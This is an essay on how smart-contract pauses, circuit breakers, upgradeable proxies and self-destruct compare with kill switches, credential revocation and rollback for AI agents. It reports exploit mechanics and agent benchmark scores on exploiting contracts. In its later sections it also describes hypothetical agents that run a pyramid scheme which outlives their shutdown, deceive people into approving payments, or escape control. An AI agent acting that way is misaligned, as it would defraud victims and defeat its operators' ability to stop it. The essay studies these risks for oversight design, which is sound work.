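# Smart-contract pauses and upgrades as a precedent for stopping and reversing AI agents

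## How smart contracts and AI agents are stopped, changed and reversed

A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain, holds assets and runs when a transaction calls it. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, is the best-known blockchain for such programs. People use them to lend, trade and move money without a bank. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on financial contracts had cost more than $5.5 billion by September 2023. An exploit uses a flaw in a contract, or in the way people administer it, to take assets or corrupt records. Many contracts have emergency controls against exploits: a pause, a limit that trips automatically, or an administrator's power to replace the code.

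An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and credentials to act on other systems over many steps. The people who run agents want emergency controls too, usually a kill switch, meaning any control that stops a running agent or cuts off its ability to act, and rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. Smart contracts have had such controls for years, under constant attack and with every transaction publicly recorded, so they are an attractive precedent. Their value as a precedent depends largely on mechanics, because pausing a contract and pausing an agent are quite different operations.

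### Transactions and reverts

A blockchain is a database shared by a network of many computers, and anyone who joins the network can read it. To change it, a user signs a request, called a transaction, with a private key, and the rest of the network has to accept it. A transaction takes effect completely or not at all. *Introduction to Smart Contracts*, part of the manual for Ethereum's main programming language, Solidity, gives the example of a transfer between two accounts. If for any reason the money cannot be added to the receiving account, it is not taken from the paying account.

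Programmers call the "not at all" case a revert, and contract code can trigger one on purpose. For instance, a line of code can require the caller to be the contract's owner. If anyone else calls, the run ends and all its changes are undone. Running out of gas (the fee that a sender pays for computation) has the same effect. In both cases, the sender does not get back the gas already used. When one contract calls another, a failure in the second also reverts the first by default, so a transaction that would change five contracts changes either all of them or none.

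The network groups transactions into blocks and puts the blocks in a single order. No transaction is guaranteed a place in the next block. An order to pause a contract is also a transaction, so it waits in the same queue as the theft it is meant to stop. A sender can bid for an earlier place by offering a higher fee. OpenZeppelin, a security company whose code library many contracts use, describes volunteers who spotted an attack in the public queue and outbid the attacker.

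A revert works only while the transaction is running. Afterwards, the chain may still drop the block containing it, but each new block on top makes that less likely, and no later command can cancel a confirmed transaction. Some networks built on Ethereum that settle there in batches can reverse transactions for a little longer. According to OpenZeppelin, Matter Labs held its batches for a set period before settlement, during which its operators could still revert them. The company planned to remove the delay eventually.

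### Fixed code, changeable data

To deploy a contract, a developer sends a transaction that has no recipient and carries code. The network runs that code and stores the output as the program at a new address. Ethereum has no instruction for overwriting that program. This is the core of immutability, the property that no single party can alter deployed code or confirmed transactions.

But each contract also has storage, a table of values that its own functions can change, such as balances, the owner's address and settings. In nearly every emergency control on Ethereum, an authorised person changes a stored value that the code reads, while the code itself stays the same.

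Developers have to build controls into a smart contract before they deploy it. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (Ivanov, Guo and Yan, 2021) points out that the account that deploys a contract does not automatically own it. If the developer writes no ownership rules, the contract has no owner and nobody can add one later. A contract also runs only when someone calls it, so an "automatic" control on Ethereum is a check that runs as part of someone's transaction.

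Wei, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Quality Assurance of Smart Contracts*, attribute much of the danger to the fact that bugs stay in deployed code, the code often controls money, and anyone in the world can call it, frequently after reading the published source. The survey also examines nine defence mechanisms.

### The pause

A pause function needs three pieces: a stored flag, a check at the head of each function that should stop, and a key whose holder may set the flag. In simplified Solidity it looks like this:

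```
bool paused;
address guardian;

function pause() external {
    require(msg.sender == guardian);
    paused = true;
}

function withdraw(uint amount) external {
    require(!paused);
    // pay out the money
}
```

Normally the pause flag is false, so the check in `withdraw` passes and the contract sends the money. When the guardian notices an attack, they sign a transaction that calls `pause`. The contract checks that the sender's address matches the stored one, then sets the flag to true. After that, every call to `withdraw` reverts at its first line, including calls from legitimate users, and the balances stay where they are.

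Most developers do not write the pause code by hand. OpenZeppelin's *Security* package provides a ready-made emergency stop that an authorised account can trigger. Importing the module does not by itself make a contract pausable, according to a comment in its code. The developer must also add the pause check to each function, and any function without it keeps working during a pause.

The flag can cover a whole protocol (the set of contracts that together provide one service) or a single function. The guardians of Compound, a lending protocol, can pause one function and leave the rest open. They form a multisig, in which a set number of keyholders must sign before an action takes effect. Its members come from the community, from security firms including OpenZeppelin, and from the company behind Compound. A common setting is four signatures out of seven, according to the Ethereum project's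 *Introduction to smart contracts*. With that setting, the group can still act after losing three keys, but no member can act alone.

A blocklist works like a pause but stops only certain addresses instead of everyone. The contract stores a list of addresses and reverts any call from them. USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, has both a pause and a blocklist, and the blocklist is mainly for addresses under US sanctions.

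All of this depends on shared storage that any function can read, which ledgers with a different design may lack. OpenZeppelin's *Pausable* module for Daml, a contract language for business networks, cannot use a global lookup to check the paused state, so even a one-bit switch must be built differently there.

### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In smart contracts, that quantity is usually the amount of money leaving the contract. Machine-learning researchers use the same name for an unrelated training technique.

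Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work* describes a rate limit on the company's service for moving tokens between blockchains. The limit works like a bucket of permission. Each transfer takes out permission equal to its size, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. The contract rejects any transfer larger than the permission left in the bucket. If the bucket has capacity C and refill rate r and starts at level L, the permission available after t seconds without a transfer is the smaller of C and L + rt.

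Chainlink's *CCIP Supported Networks Testnet* lists, for one route between two test networks, a transfer allowance capped at $1,000,000 that refills at $277 a second, or roughly $1 million an hour. Suppose a thief found a flaw in a contract that had those settings and held $50 million. A request for the full amount would fail, but the thief could take $1 million immediately, which would use up the allowance. Taking another $100,000 would then require a six-minute wait, and taking everything would need about 49 hours.

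A cap of "a million an hour" of this kind permits almost two million in the worst hour. During the first hour, the thief can take the full bucket and also whatever flows back in, a total of $1,997,200. Hyperlane, another service that links blockchains, refills an empty bucket over one day, so up to twice the nominal cap can leave within a day.

Designs differ in how they handle transfers over the limit. On Hyperlane, the transfer reverts and the user has to try again later. Wormhole, also a token bridge, can queue the transfer instead and release it once the limit expires, with a default window of 24 hours. A proposed Ethereum standard would temporarily halt all token outflows from a protocol once a chosen metric passes its threshold.

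A contract can measure more than the money leaving it. Chen and colleagues use the term circuit breaker for any run-time check of a condition that should always hold, and their example shows why such a check is useful. Harvest Finance ran a vault that took deposits in USDC and issued receipts for them. On 26 October 2020 an attacker borrowed a large sum and used it to distort a price the vault relied on. The attacker then deposited 49.98 million USDC, received too many receipts, let the price fall back and redeemed the receipts for 50.30 million. The attacker did this three times in one transaction. No guardian can pause anything between the first round and the third, because a transaction is visible to the rest of the network only once it is complete.

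A check inside the vault would have run during the attack. The deposit raised the total number of receipts from about 128 million to 179 million. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the vault had capped the total at 160 million, each round would have earned too little to cover the cost of moving the price. They found no earlier transaction that this cap would have blocked.

### The upgradeable proxy

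Pausing a faulty contract does not repair it. To allow repairs, developers use an upgradeable proxy, a contract that keeps a fixed address and its data but runs code from a second contract that an administrator can replace.

The trick depends on an Ethereum instruction called DELEGATECALL. In a normal call from contract A to contract B, B's code works on B's data. With DELEGATECALL, B's code reads and writes A's data instead, as Palladino, a lead developer at OpenZeppelin, explains.

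Suppose Alice has 100 tokens in a contract of this kind. Her balance is stored in the proxy, along with the address of the current logic contract. Alice calls `withdraw` on the proxy. The proxy has no function of that name, so a catch-all routine looks up the logic contract's address and forwards the request by DELEGATECALL. The logic contract's withdrawal code then runs against the proxy's storage, reads Alice's balance of 100 and pays her.

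Now somebody finds a bug in `withdraw`. The developers deploy a corrected logic contract at a new address, and the administrator sends one transaction that replaces the old address in the proxy with the new one. Alice keeps using the same address, and her balance has not moved, but different code will read it. The rules for her money have changed, and she had no say in it. The Ethereum project's guide *Upgrading smart contracts* says that this is not mutability, which is right in a strict sense because both logic contracts still exist unaltered, but the distinction makes little difference to Alice.

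The old logic contract remains on the chain, so the administrator can also go back to it by restoring its address. This reverts the program but leaves its data unchanged. New logic could rewrite balances stored in the proxy, but a contract can write only to its own storage, so an upgrade cannot recover tokens that a thief has already moved to somebody else's account on another contract.

According to OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, any form of governance can control upgrades, such as a single address, a multisig or a community vote. Some projects add a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving an upgrade and executing it, which gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw. The delay also slows urgent repairs, as *Upgrading smart contracts* acknowledges.

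If a contract has no proxy, its developers can still deploy a replacement, copy the balances to it and persuade everyone to switch, or point their website at the new version. The old contract keeps running for anyone who calls it directly.

An admin key lets its holder pause, upgrade or otherwise override a contract, and such powers were already common in 2021. Ivanov and colleagues collected 84,062 distinct Ethereum contracts, labelled 385 of them by hand and trained a classifier to recognise tokens whose owner could act on other people's holdings. It classified almost 90 per cent of tokens of the standard type, ERC20, this way. The powers they looked for included creating or destroying balances, redirecting users to new code, and pausing the contract.

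### Self-destruct, the literal kill switch

Ethereum once had an instruction that worked as a kill switch, originally named SUICIDE and later SELFDESTRUCT. When a contract executed it, the network sent the contract's remaining ether (Ethereum's own currency) to an address the caller chose and deleted the contract's code and storage. Ivanov and colleagues reproduce a real example, a function named `kill` with a one-line body that only the administrator could call.

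SELFDESTRUCT was a crude emergency stop. The contract's address still existed after deletion, and any ether sent there was lost. Deletion also did not undo the contract's past transactions, which remained in the chain's history. Most developers seem to have used the instruction for other purposes, such as discarding temporary contracts. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023), a study for the Ethereum Foundation, counted 549,263 uses over about 2.2 million blocks. In 402,549 of them, about 73 per cent, the same transaction created and destroyed the contract.

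The instruction also let developers get around immutability by destroying a contract and later creating a different one at the same address. Dedaub found only 735 instances of this among longer-lived contracts, but an attacker used it in 2023 against Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of payments. After the community voted for a proposal, the attacker swapped the code that would carry it out.

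In March 2024, a network-wide upgrade introduced EIP-6780. Since then, SELFDESTRUCT sends the contract's ether away but deletes nothing, unless it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. *Next steps in the Purge* (Buterin, 2024) gives two reasons for the change. First, deleting a large contract could clear an unlimited number of storage entries in a single block, which complicated the software that every participant runs. Second, a contract that has code at the start of a transaction now has the same code at the end, which was not always true before. According to the discussion of *EIP-6780*, its designers kept the exception because existing contracts depended on it and because data that appears and disappears within one transaction is easy to track.

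The change applied to every contract on the network, including old ones, whatever settings their developers had used. If a team wrote a `kill` function in 2021 as its emergency stop, that function now withdraws the contract's ether but leaves all the other functions working, even though the team's code hasn't changed. The Solidity team now advises anyone who wants to deactivate a contract to change a stored value that makes all its functions revert, which amounts to a permanent pause.

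The instruction will probably be limited further. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes to end the last cases in which it can destroy ether. A replay of the chain up to about block 25 million found two such cases since the 2024 upgrade. The plan for Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals includes the change. It schedules activation on a test network for 6 October 2026 but doesn't yet give a date for the main network.

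### Other blockchains

Ethereum leaves stopping, changing and reversing to whoever writes the contract, and offers no external switch. Other platforms have made different choices. Seneviratne (2024), in *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"*, compared nine of them in light of the EU's Data Act, which requires smart contracts for data sharing to allow safe termination and interruption.

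BNB Smart Chain runs the same kind of code as Ethereum and works the same way. Solana has no external switch either, but a developer can deploy a program through a loader that allows it to be replaced later. On Cardano, developers write the conditions for stopping into the contract itself, and holders of the currency can vote on changes if the contract allows it. Hyperledger Fabric is a closed network of organisations that know one another. Its administrators can stop or remove a contract directly, but the participating organisations must agree to an upgrade. Corda, which banks and other firms use for private dealings, also lets network operators intervene.

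Seneviratne concludes that closed networks can provide termination more easily because somebody is in charge. She lists self-destruct among Ethereum's tools but warns that it might not last. Since Ethereum's 2024 upgrade, self-destruct can no longer delete contracts already in service.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, carries out the agent's actions, such as paying a company's suppliers.

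1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the record of the work so far.
2. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, for example a payment of €12,300 on a certain invoice.
3. The harness reads that text and sends the request to the bank, together with a credential that the company has given it, such as a secret key or a temporary token.
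4. The bank carries out the payment and returns a confirmation. The harness adds this to the record and goes back to the first step.

The agent's loop ends when the model produces a final answer, when the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost, or when somebody stops it. The model may run on its developer's servers and the harness on a rented cloud machine, while a bank processes the payment. These systems have different owners, and "switching off the agent" means something different in each.

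An operator interrupts an agent by stopping its loop, either by pressing a button or by ending the process. The harness then sends nothing more to the model or the tools. This doesn't require the model's cooperation, as long as the harness runs somewhere the model cannot alter. Stopping the loop does not stop a request that has already reached the bank, or anything the agent has started elsewhere, such as a scheduled job or a second agent with its own loop.

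To revoke an agent's access, the bank or the company's own login system cancels the agent's credential so that requests carrying it fail. The loop may well keep running, with the model proposing payments that no longer go through. Revocation takes longer to work on some services, because they check only a token's signature and expiry date and accept a cancelled token until it expires. An agent with credentials for eight services needs eight revocations, unless they all depend on one login.

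Operators can also revert an agent to an earlier version by restoring its previous model, instructions or tool code. These are not fixed on a blockchain, so operators do not have to provide for the change in advance as a contract's developers must, although an operator who rents the model depends on the supplier to keep the old one available. Reverting the agent does not undo changes to its data. If it keeps notes or a customer database, the restored version will read whatever the faulty version wrote there, much as new logic behind a proxy inherits the old balances.

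None of these steps brings back the €12,300. Undoing an agent's effects requires changes to the systems it acted on. An administrator might restore a database from a backup. When the old state cannot be restored, the remaining option is a compensating action, which offsets the original action without erasing it, as a refund offsets a payment. Some effects, such as an email that its recipient has read, can be neither reversed nor offset, so the kinds of reversibility need separate treatment.

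Agents also lack anything as broad as a revert. A single database can usually cancel a half-finished change, much as Ethereum does. But if an agent books a freight slot, pays a deposit and then fails to reserve a warehouse, the carrier and the bank have already completed their parts, and no shared transaction covers all three steps. Replacing the agent's software afterward doesn't cancel what the company owes the carrier.

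The table below sets each contract control beside the agent control that comes closest to it in operation.

| Contract control | Nearest agent control | Main difference in mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Revert of a transaction | Database transaction around one tool call | A revert spans every contract in the chain of calls; a database transaction stops at the edge of one system |
| Pause function | Interrupting the loop | A pause shuts out all callers; an interrupt stops one agent and leaves the services open |
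| Blocklist | Revoking a credential | A blocklist admits every address not on it; a service admits only holders of a valid credential |
| Circuit breaker | Spending or rate limit on a tool | The contract's check runs inside each transaction; an agent's limit can sit in the harness or at the service |
| Upgradeable proxy | Restoring an earlier model, instructions or tool code | A contract needs the proxy from the day of deployment; an agent needs only a saved version |
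| Self-destruct, before March 2024 | Deleting the agent's installation | Self-destruct removed the only running instance; other copies of an agent may exist |
| Compensating transfer | Refund, correction or restored backup | On the blockchain, whoever now controls the assets must act; elsewhere a bank or administrator sometimes can |

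## What the nine defence mechanisms are and what has been measured

Seven of the nine defence mechanisms in the survey by Wei and colleagues work before a contract is deployed, so most of them are not emergency controls. The list includes upgradeable proxies only as one form of repair and does not include pausing.

### Seven mechanisms before deployment, two after

Five of the nine mechanisms search code for bugs, and one bug can illustrate all five. Suppose a contract's `withdraw` function sends the money first and reduces the caller's balance afterwards. If the caller is a contract, the payment triggers its code, which can call `withdraw` again before its balance is reduced. In 2016 an attacker used this flaw, called reentrancy, to take about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO.

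- Formal verification tries to prove a stated property mathematically, for example that no caller ever receives more than their balance. Here the proof would fail. Writing such proofs often takes a person's help.
- Symbolic execution runs the contract with symbols in place of actual inputs and uses a solver to work out whether any input leads to a second payment. In a complex contract there may be too many paths to explore.
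- Fuzzing calls the contract over and over with random or abnormal inputs until something breaks. It finds shallow bugs more easily than deep ones.
- Intermediate representation means translating the code into a form that is easier to search. A tool can then look for a known pattern, in this case a payment ahead of a balance update.
- Machine learning trains a model on earlier contracts to recognise vulnerable ones. Wei and colleagues put general-purpose language models here too.

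Two more mechanisms are applied before deployment, though neither would have helped The DAO. Gas estimation predicts how much gas a function will use, so that it does not run out halfway, and privacy techniques hide a contract's data from the public.

The remaining two mechanisms are runtime monitoring and post-deployment repair. Repair means either moving the data to a new contract or replacing the logic behind a proxy. The survey gives monitoring and repair two subheadings each, so counting the subheadings separately would raise the total from nine to eleven.

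Monitoring comes closest to an emergency stop. ÆGIS stores patterns of known attacks and reverts any transaction that matches one, and the community can vote on new patterns. ContractGuard looks for abnormal changes in a contract's data, and can roll them back and alert users. Both act only on the suspicious activity, so everyone else can keep using the contract. A pause also affects other users, but the guardian can trigger it without knowing how the attack works.

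Other researchers have drawn much the same boundary. *Security Defense For Smart Contracts* (2023) sorts 133 products and research tools into eight methods. About 83 per cent of the products and tools produce a report for a human to read, and only four take an action such as stopping a transaction. The paper lists OpenZeppelin's code library, which includes the pause module, but classifies it under "code synthesis", as a way of producing safer code.

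Pauses appear instead in research on governance. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a review of how communities run protocols by vote, groups them with freezes, circuit breakers and emergency multisigs as ways of shifting authority when a vote would take too long. It compares them by who may act, how many must sign, how long the power lasts and who reviews its use. This comparison describes the controls well but does not measure how often they succeed.

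### What the detection tests found

Wei and colleagues acknowledge a "notable lack of empirical evidence" on how effective all these methods are. Their experiment covers only the detection tools. From a list of 169, they picked 14 that were publicly available, documented, able to read source code and designed to find vulnerabilities. They ran each tool on 110 contracts, with ten contracts for each of ten kinds of flaw and ten safe contracts.

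GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 84 of the 100 flaws. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, found 64, and Mythril, a symbolic execution tool, found 54. Maian, which covers only one of the ten kinds of flaw, found 4. Average running times ranged from one second to 48 minutes.

The language models also raised many false alarms. GPT-4o flagged seven of the ten safe contracts and Llama flagged all ten, while seven of the older tools flagged none. These false alarms hardly affect the scores because there were ten flawed contracts for every safe one. A tool that flagged every contract would be right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-4o.

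The survey also cites a much worse result, that tools could have prevented only 8 per cent of the attacks in one dataset. The figure comes from *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, in which Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five tools on the contracts behind 127 real attacks with total losses of $2.3 billion. In 95 of the attacks, the flaw was one that none of the tools looks for, such as a manipulated price or a missing check. The tools detected 11 of the other 32 attacks, which is 8.7 per cent of the 127. Those 11 attacks cost $149 million and all exploited reentrancy. Slither, a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it), detected every one.

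Even "could have prevented" is generous, because the developers would have had to run Slither, pick the right warning out of many and then fix the bug. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that many such tools have not become common in professional audits. However, Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that semi-automated tools, which need a person to write down what the contract should do, might have prevented another 47 attacks. They did not run any of those tools, so this number is a guess about which attacks fall within the tools' scope.

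The choice of cases has an enormous effect on these scores. Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, tested six tools on 653 real contracts, 275 of them safe. They included three long-known kinds of flaw and left out newer ones such as price manipulation, partly because detection rates would have been close to zero. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare the tools with one another, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how many thefts the tools would prevent. Four tools went through all three evaluations:

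| Tool | Flaws found out of 100 (Wei and colleagues) | Real attacks detected, out of those within the tool's scope (Chaliasos and colleagues) | Share of reentrancy flaws found (Abdelaziz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 30 | 11 of 20 | 99% |
| Mythril | 54 | 1 of 24 | 20% |
| ConFuzzius | 42 | 1 of 22 | 98% |
| Oyente | 18 | 0 of 20 | 97% |

Mythril's results vary especially widely between evaluations. It found nine of the ten reentrancy examples in the first and a fifth of them in the third.

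### Tests of repair

Researchers have also begun to test repairs written by AI agents. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real exploits and set agents three tasks: find the flaw, exploit it and patch it. The patching task used 94 contracts with upgradeable proxies and gave agents the attack transaction and the name of the vulnerable function. The test installs the new logic behind the proxy on a copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack, then replays the attack and earlier legitimate transactions. A patch passes only if the attack fails and all the legitimate transactions succeed.

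OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led on the first two tasks, scoring 37.5 per cent on detection and 43.7 per cent on exploitation. Its patches blocked the attack in 47.9 per cent of cases, but only 23.4 per cent also kept every legitimate transaction working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9 per cent of cases but did both in only 1.1 per cent. A patch that blocks legitimate users as well as the attacker has roughly the same effect as a pause. Both Gemini's patches and a pause would have scored almost perfectly if the test had counted only blocked attacks.

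An earlier benchmark, EVMBench, led to a different conclusion about what agents find difficult. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the benchmark used 120 flaws from code-review contests, and its creators concluded that agents struggled mainly with finding flaws, not repairing them. A patch had to defeat an exploit test and pass the project's own tests. The results may differ because replaying real users' transactions is a harder test for a patch, though the two sets of flaws also differ.

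### What an efficacy record for pauses would need

None of these experiments measures a pause. To find out how often pausing works, researchers would need a list of attacks on contracts that had a working pause, including the attacks in which nobody used it or somebody used it too late.

The closest existing collection is in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026). Elem and Talmon started with 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026 and removed economic collapses, frauds and other cases that no emergency control could have addressed, which left 601 technical exploits. In 130 of these, somebody used an emergency control, anything from a pause to a change in the rules of a whole blockchain. They then chose 52 cases with verified timing and outcomes for closer study, including how quickly each kind of authority acted.

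The 601 incidents are those where a control could in theory have applied, whether or not the contract had one. The 471 without an intervention may include contracts that had no pause and contracts whose guardians did not respond, and only the second group counts against pausing. For upgrades, Huang and colleagues partly show how many contracts had the control. Of their 541 exploited contracts, 153 used a proxy, so at most 28 per cent could have received new code that way. Ivanov and colleagues' count of tokens with powerful owners and a 2023 classification of upgradeable proxies by Bodell and colleagues help to show how common and varied such powers are, but not how often an upgrade stopped a theft in progress.

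A record also needs an estimate of what the thief would have taken without the control. Simply comparing incidents with and without an intervention would make emergency controls appear to increase losses, probably because people intervene when a lot of money is at stake. In Elem and Talmon's data, the 130 incidents with an intervention account for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion total. They average about $58 million each, thirteen times the $4.4 million average for the rest.

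Estimating how much a pause saved in each case is also difficult. Suppose a thief takes $10 million from a protocol holding $50 million before the guardian pauses it. If the flaw exposed everything, the pause saved $40 million, or 80 per cent of the money at risk. If it exposed only one pool of $12 million, the pause saved $2 million, or 17 per cent. A team reporting on its own response has a reason to prefer the first calculation, because it makes the response look more effective.

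Blockchains offer some help here, because researchers can rerun an old attack on a copy of the chain. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) reruns 28 exploits, each against an automatic rule that would have blocked it. Rerunning an attack against a pause is less conclusive, because researchers must assume when the guardian would have acted and what the thief would have done next. A pause's usefulness also depends on whether there was time to act. *SoK* (2022), the study of 181 incidents from which Chaliasos and colleagues drew their cases, found that 56 per cent of attacks did not happen in a single transaction. Real attacks occasionally provide a comparison group. In November 2025, an attack on the exchange Balancer hit some pools whose pause had expired and others that the team could still pause.

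Lists of exploits mostly cover losses, so they may omit incidents in which a guardian paused a contract before the thief took anything. This makes pausing look worse than it is. The lists may also omit pauses over false alarms, which lock users out of their money, and leaving those out makes pausing look better. Elem and Talmon include some preventive interventions, but they verified their 52 cases partly through official post-mortems, which teams are probably keener to publish after a success.

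Fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits account for about 80 per cent of the losses, so adding or removing one large case can change any estimate of the money saved. Some stolen money is also recovered for reasons unrelated to a contract's controls. In 2023, a thief took $197 million from the lending protocol Euler and returned the funds after negotiation, and Elem and Talmon do not treat the case as a clean example of on-chain containment.

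## Three views of the precedent

No published study seems to have tested whether the record of emergency controls in smart contracts predicts how similar controls will work on AI agents. A direct test would need matching records for both, showing when somebody noticed each incident and when the stop took effect. Elem and Talmon collected these times for some contract incidents, but apparently nobody has done so for agents.

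The record of smart-contract pauses and upgrades can be read as a useful precedent for AI agents, as a warning, or as the wrong comparison. Only the first view has defenders who have written about applying contract controls to agents, and they defend a narrow version of it. The other two views combine claims by people who wrote only about contracts or only about agents, and some of them would probably not accept the combination.

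### The contract record as a useful precedent

The case for the precedent starts from the similarity between smart contracts and AI agents. Both are programs that act without a person approving each step, and both can move money faster than anyone can react. Contract failures have also been public for a decade, whereas a company can usually keep quiet when its agent misdirects a payment. If the similarity holds, people who design kill switches for agents should study what contract developers have already tried.

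Bill Marino and Ari Juels come closest to this view in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (2016), which starts from a gap between law and code. When the parties or a court cancel an ordinary contract, the main effect is that courts will no longer enforce it, but the code of a cancelled smart contract keeps making payments.

Contract law lets people undo a contract or alter it. Either can happen because one party reserved the right to do so, because the parties agree, or because a court orders it. Marino and Juels wrote standards for all six combinations, with three requirements in common:

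- The contract stops carrying out the cancelled terms. If the parties are replacing a term, the new version starts at the same moment.
- Only those entitled to make the change can trigger it, whether that is one party, all the parties together or the court.
- The contract automatically pays for anything already done under the terms that are ending.

If one party has reserved the right to cancel, the contract must also check any conditions on that right, such as a cancellation fee. A kill switch does much less, since the usual pause function checks who is calling and stops the code without compensating anyone.

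Marino and Juels wrote sample code to see whether Ethereum could meet the standards. Their longest example is a labour contract in which the hirer has deposited the whole wage. The worker proposes a sum for the work done so far, and the hirer can terminate only after approving it. On termination, the contract pays the worker that sum and a termination fee, then self-destructs.

The example has two problems. First, a worker can block the termination indefinitely by never proposing a sum. The court's function has the same precondition, so either party can block the court, although under the standards neither may have that power. Second, the self-destruct instruction sends the remaining balance to the worker, so a hirer who terminated halfway through would lose the entire wage. Marino and Juels warn that the code leaves out edge cases, and nobody should judge a prototype too harshly. Still,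 the example shows that emergency code can have its own bugs, and that if a stop has to wait for a fair settlement, whoever gains from delay can block it. An operator whose agent is paying the wrong suppliers would do better to stop it first and settle the unfinished transactions afterwards.

Marino and Juels also described an off-state, much like the permanent pause that the Solidity team now recommends. They thought it arguably better than self-destruct, and it has lasted better, because it still works after Ethereum's 2024 upgrade. They also suggested putting individual terms in satellite contracts and storing the satellites' addresses in the main contract, so that the parties could replace a term by changing an address. The upgradeable proxy does much the same for a contract's whole logic.

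In Hacking Distributed's *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016), Marino pointed out that the thief who attacked The DAO in June 2016 had to call one function, `splitDAO`, repeatedly. If the developers had provided a way to disable or replace that function, somebody could have stopped the theft soon after noticing it. Marino preferred replacement because disabling the function would have crippled the fund permanently.

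Marino also suggested holding payouts in temporary escrow, so that cancelling the fund would automatically return the money to investors. This seems the better idea for agents, because a pause helps only if somebody reacts during the theft, while escrow gives them until the holding period ends. However, escrow also delays all legitimate payments.

Marino suggested that either all the parties, acting unanimously, or a trusted authority such as Ethereum's founders could cancel a contract. The investors in a public fund would never all agree in an emergency, so in practice only the trusted authority could cancel.

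Nine years later, Marino and Juels (2025) turned to AI agents in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper they revised in 2026. They argue that cryptocurrency makes agents more dangerous in ways that ordinary money does not. Payments don't go through a bank, nobody can reverse a confirmed transaction, accounts carry no names, and a contract can guarantee payment to people who have no reason to trust its author. Agents also make mistakes (some have already sent cryptocurrency to the wrong place), may pursue goals their developers did not intend, and can operate in large numbers.

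They name three resulting dangers. "Autonomy" means that people may be unable to stop or reverse the agent's actions. "Anonymity" means that people may be unable to trace those actions to an agent, or even to tell that an agent was involved. "Automaticity" means that guaranteed payment attracts suppliers and accomplices, perhaps long after somebody has shut the agent down.

Their running example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract and publishes it. Even if the operator then switches the agent off, the contract keeps taking money from new victims. A kill switch for the agent is therefore not enough, and Marino and Juels propose that researchers investigate several controls from the blockchain world:

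- limits on how much cryptocurrency an agent receives and spends
- multisig wallets that also need a signature from a person or a more trusted agent
- reversible transactions
- kill switches in smart contracts

They also want developers to test agents for harmful blockchain behaviour before release, exchanges and wallet companies to monitor agents' accounts, and payment platforms to require evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, for unusual transactions. They acknowledge that an agent might deceive people into approving requests without really checking them. The paper calls for research on all of these controls and includes no experiments on them.

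A contract has a kill switch only if its author includes one, and an agent running a fraud has no reason to. To guarantee one, somebody would have to control the tool the agent uses to publish contracts, or the network would have to force the code into every contract, as Marino suggested in 2016. Marino and Juels also want to apply these controls only to agents, so that human users will accept them, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to tell an agent's transactions from a person's. In practice, the controls would mostly bind agents whose operators cooperate. That is enough for a company worried about its own agent's mistakes, but not for catching a criminal's agent or one that has escaped control.

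Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are easier to stop than their argument assumes. Exchanges can demand identification, the issuers of dollar-linked tokens can freeze accounts, and Ethereum's community has reversed a theft at least once. They explain that their proposed defences often rely on these exceptions. Some of their best tools therefore come from the parts of the cryptocurrency system that most resemble banks.

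The narrow version of this view, that an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can use the same spending limits and multisigs as anyone else, is hard to dispute and needs no analogy. The broader claim, that the contract record is also evidence about agents that handle bank payments or run infrastructure, goes further than Marino and Juels do.

### The contract record as a warning

A pessimist can argue from the same decade of incidents that stops tend to come too late and that the power to stop is itself dangerous. In the attack on Harvest Finance, several rounds of the theft fitted inside a single transaction, and no guardian could step in between them. Attacks that need many transactions leave more time, so the typical case matters more than the worst one.

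The second claim comes mainly from Elem and Talmon, who describe an "immutability–intervention paradox". Users demand intervention during a crisis, but the rest of the time they see the same power as a back door. The power gives attackers another target and changes whom users have to trust. Even if nobody ever uses it, it may lower a protocol's value. Entire blockchains can have such powers, as well as individual contracts. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks in which 16 already had functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

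Whoever steals an administrator's key gets the administrator's powers. In 2021, when self-destruct still deleted contracts, Ivanov and colleagues described an extreme example in which an attacker who impersonated the administrator could destroy all the users' assets in a single transaction. The power to reverse payments carries a similar risk. When developers proposed reversible tokens for Ethereum, the news outlet Forkast reported concerns that members of the panel deciding on reversals might collude. Supporters replied that the tokens would be optional and that anyone could see from the contract that its payments were reversible.

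Elem and Talmon also compare emergency controls with states of emergency in democracies. A small group has little legitimacy, but it can act quickly when a vote might take too long. Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. Something similar could easily happen with agents if an engineer gets unrestricted access during an incident and nobody takes it away afterwards.

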